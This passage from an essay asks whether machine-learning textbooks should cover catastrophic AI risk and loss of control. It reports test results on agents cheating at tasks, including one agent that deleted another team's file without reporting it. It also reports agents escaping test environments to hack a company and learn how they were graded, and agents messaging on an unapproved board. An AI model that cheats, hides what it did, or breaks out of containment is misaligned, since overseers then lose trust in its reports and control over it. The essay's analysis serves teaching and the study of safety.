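A textbook is supposed to contain established knowledge, and no AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. Even Critch and Krueger concede that thinking about future global catastrophes from AI involves a great deal of speculation.

However, textbook authors do speculate about other things. Mitchell looked forward to houses that learn to save energy, and Goodfellow and colleagues devoted one of their book's three parts to research that might matter later. It would be odd to allow speculation about benefits but not about harms.

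There is also much more evidence now. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

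These rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the rates show that misspecified objectives cause problems in current products as well as in hypothetical bottle factories. Even an agent with the lowest rate would cheat on about eight in a thousand such tasks.

Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control", one of its four areas of catastrophic risk, but a deleted file is far less serious than a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would also need access to something dangerous and the ability to do enormous damage with it, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. A cheating rate measures none of these conditions. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) states the inference that would connect cheating to catastrophe. Some support for this inference comes from Anthropic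 research, cited by Faisal, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

Reports from users mostly describe small harms. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who had no trouble had no reason to post, so the collection can't show how common such harm is.

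The incidents of summer 2026 come closer to a loss of control. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test graded them. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

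Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four such break-ins and nothing else as bad. In all four, the test's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. These cases are therefore evidence of human error in containing a model as well as of what the model was willing to do. Experts disagree about what the summer's incidents mean. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis for alignment, and propose a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's.

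Low cheating rates don't rule out serious risk either. Britain's AI Security Institute treats the figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that looks for cheating may miss some. The institute also warns that the consequences could grow with the models' abilities even if the rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the rate fell from 8% to 0.8% but each case did a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm would be ten times as large by Hendrycks's risk equation.

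Authors therefore no longer have a good reason to leave out loss of control as too speculative, though they should separate measurements from inferences. They could report the cheating tests and the break-ins as results, then present the further steps to a catastrophe as a disputed argument, all in about two pages.

### Will it date, and who can write it?

Some of those two pages would date quickly. In early December, Gray Swan's newest results covered models released in mid-November, and no printed book can keep up with that. General claims can date too. In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems then in use were too limited to pose existential risks. An author repeating that in 2026 would need a new argument for it.

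Instructors put up with outdated material in technical textbooks. The Czech course that recommended Duda, Hart and Stork's textbook warned students that parts of it were obsolete. The basic reasoning about safety has lasted better than many algorithms. Wiener's bottle factory example dates from 1960, and the formula that makes it worthwhile for a cleaning robot to dump dirt was already in Sutton and Barto's 1998 edition. An author can print the reasoning and put the latest measurements on the book's website.

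Lack of expertise is a more serious objection. Prince wanted a philosopher's help even to write about ethics, and writing about catastrophic risk may also require some knowledge of weapons, computer security and politics. Expertise in machine learning doesn't guarantee a stable opinion, as Bengio's change of view shows. These are good reasons for an author not to print a personal estimate of the chance of extinction.

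Lack of expertise is a weak reason to omit badly chosen rewards or off switches that an agent can disable, because machine learning researchers are the experts on those problems. On topics outside their expertise, textbook writers can invite contributors, as Murphy did for many technical sections.

### Nearer harms and the word "safety"

An author who shares Zhang and colleagues' priorities may fear that students will remember the robot apocalypse and forget the loan applicants.

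How much coverage of catastrophic risk displaces coverage of present harms depends on the space available. Hendrycks's textbook leaves most present harms to other authors. But in a 700-page general textbook, two pages on catastrophic risk are more likely to replace two pages on Boltzmann machines than material on bias. The subjects also overlap. Critch and Krueger argue that fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of existential safety if AI systems gain much more influence, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

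In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a different case against giving catastrophe a central place. They object to defining AI safety by existential risk, though they don't want to downplay that risk. They argue that this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

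To show how broad the field is, they reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they address. Some papers count under more than one type:

| Type of risk | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| Misspecified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
| Changing distributions | 47 |
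| Undesirable behaviour | 20 |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the smallest group, but the method makes this result more likely. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" also picks up statistical work on noisy data. Their search ended in November 2023 and, as they acknowledge, left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. A count of papers also measures what researchers work on, which may be a poor guide to what is most dangerous.

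People who worry most about extinction can answer that a broad definition hides the largest danger. Critch and Krueger's distinction between safety and existential safety supports this answer. They warn that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security". A student might finish Huang and colleagues' *Machine Learning Safety* able to prove that a small change won't fool a stop sign classifier, and think this is what AI safety involves.

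A textbook author can fairly easily follow both sides' advice by using "safety" for everything from noisy data to extinction, while giving catastrophic risk its own name and heading. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry about resistance is also a reason to teach misspecified rewards before mentioning extinction. Students who then reject the argument about extinction will still understand how a misspecified reward leads the robot to dump the dirt.

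### A separate course or short modules

An author can also leave the subject to another course. This fits the value-free ideal that many engineers hold. But surveys of syllabi found ethics in only a minority of AI courses, so many students may never study ethics elsewhere, and those who do may not apply it. Grosz, Grant and colleagues taught two Harvard electives that combined ethics with computer science. They noticed that even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it when they had a technical design task (*Embedded EthiCS*, 2018).

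Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme puts ethics into technical courses. A philosopher, usually an advanced PhD student, works with the course's instructor to find an ethical problem in the technical material, then teaches it in one or two class sessions and sets an assignment. In the machine learning course, students discussed an employer whose hiring results correlated with race, then designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices. Grosz and colleagues found that the modules worked best when the assignment counted towards the grade and the instructor came to the session.

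Fourteen courses took part in the pilot between spring 2017 and spring 2018. Privacy appears in three of the module titles, but none contains "safety", "control", "catastrophe" or "existential". With so little time per course, nearer harms can easily displace catastrophic risk, though Zhang and colleagues might fear the reverse.

The two designs suit different material. Suppose 200 students take a machine learning course with a two-session module, and 20 take a 20-session elective on AI safety. Both provide 400 student-sessions, but the module reaches ten times as many people, including those who would never choose the elective. The module suits problems that follow from the mathematics. A reinforcement learning class could calculate when the cleaning robot gains by disabling its off switch, then discuss who should be able to stop it. Weapons control and races between companies fit better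 in a separate course because they need more background than one session allows.

How much students retain from either design is less clear. In the Harvard pilot, over 80% of students in every course agreed that the session was interesting, but they answered the survey soon after the class. Grosz and colleagues expect the effect to build over several courses, which these surveys couldn't measure. A better test would be to give students a design task a year later, without mentioning ethics or safety, and count how many notice the problem.
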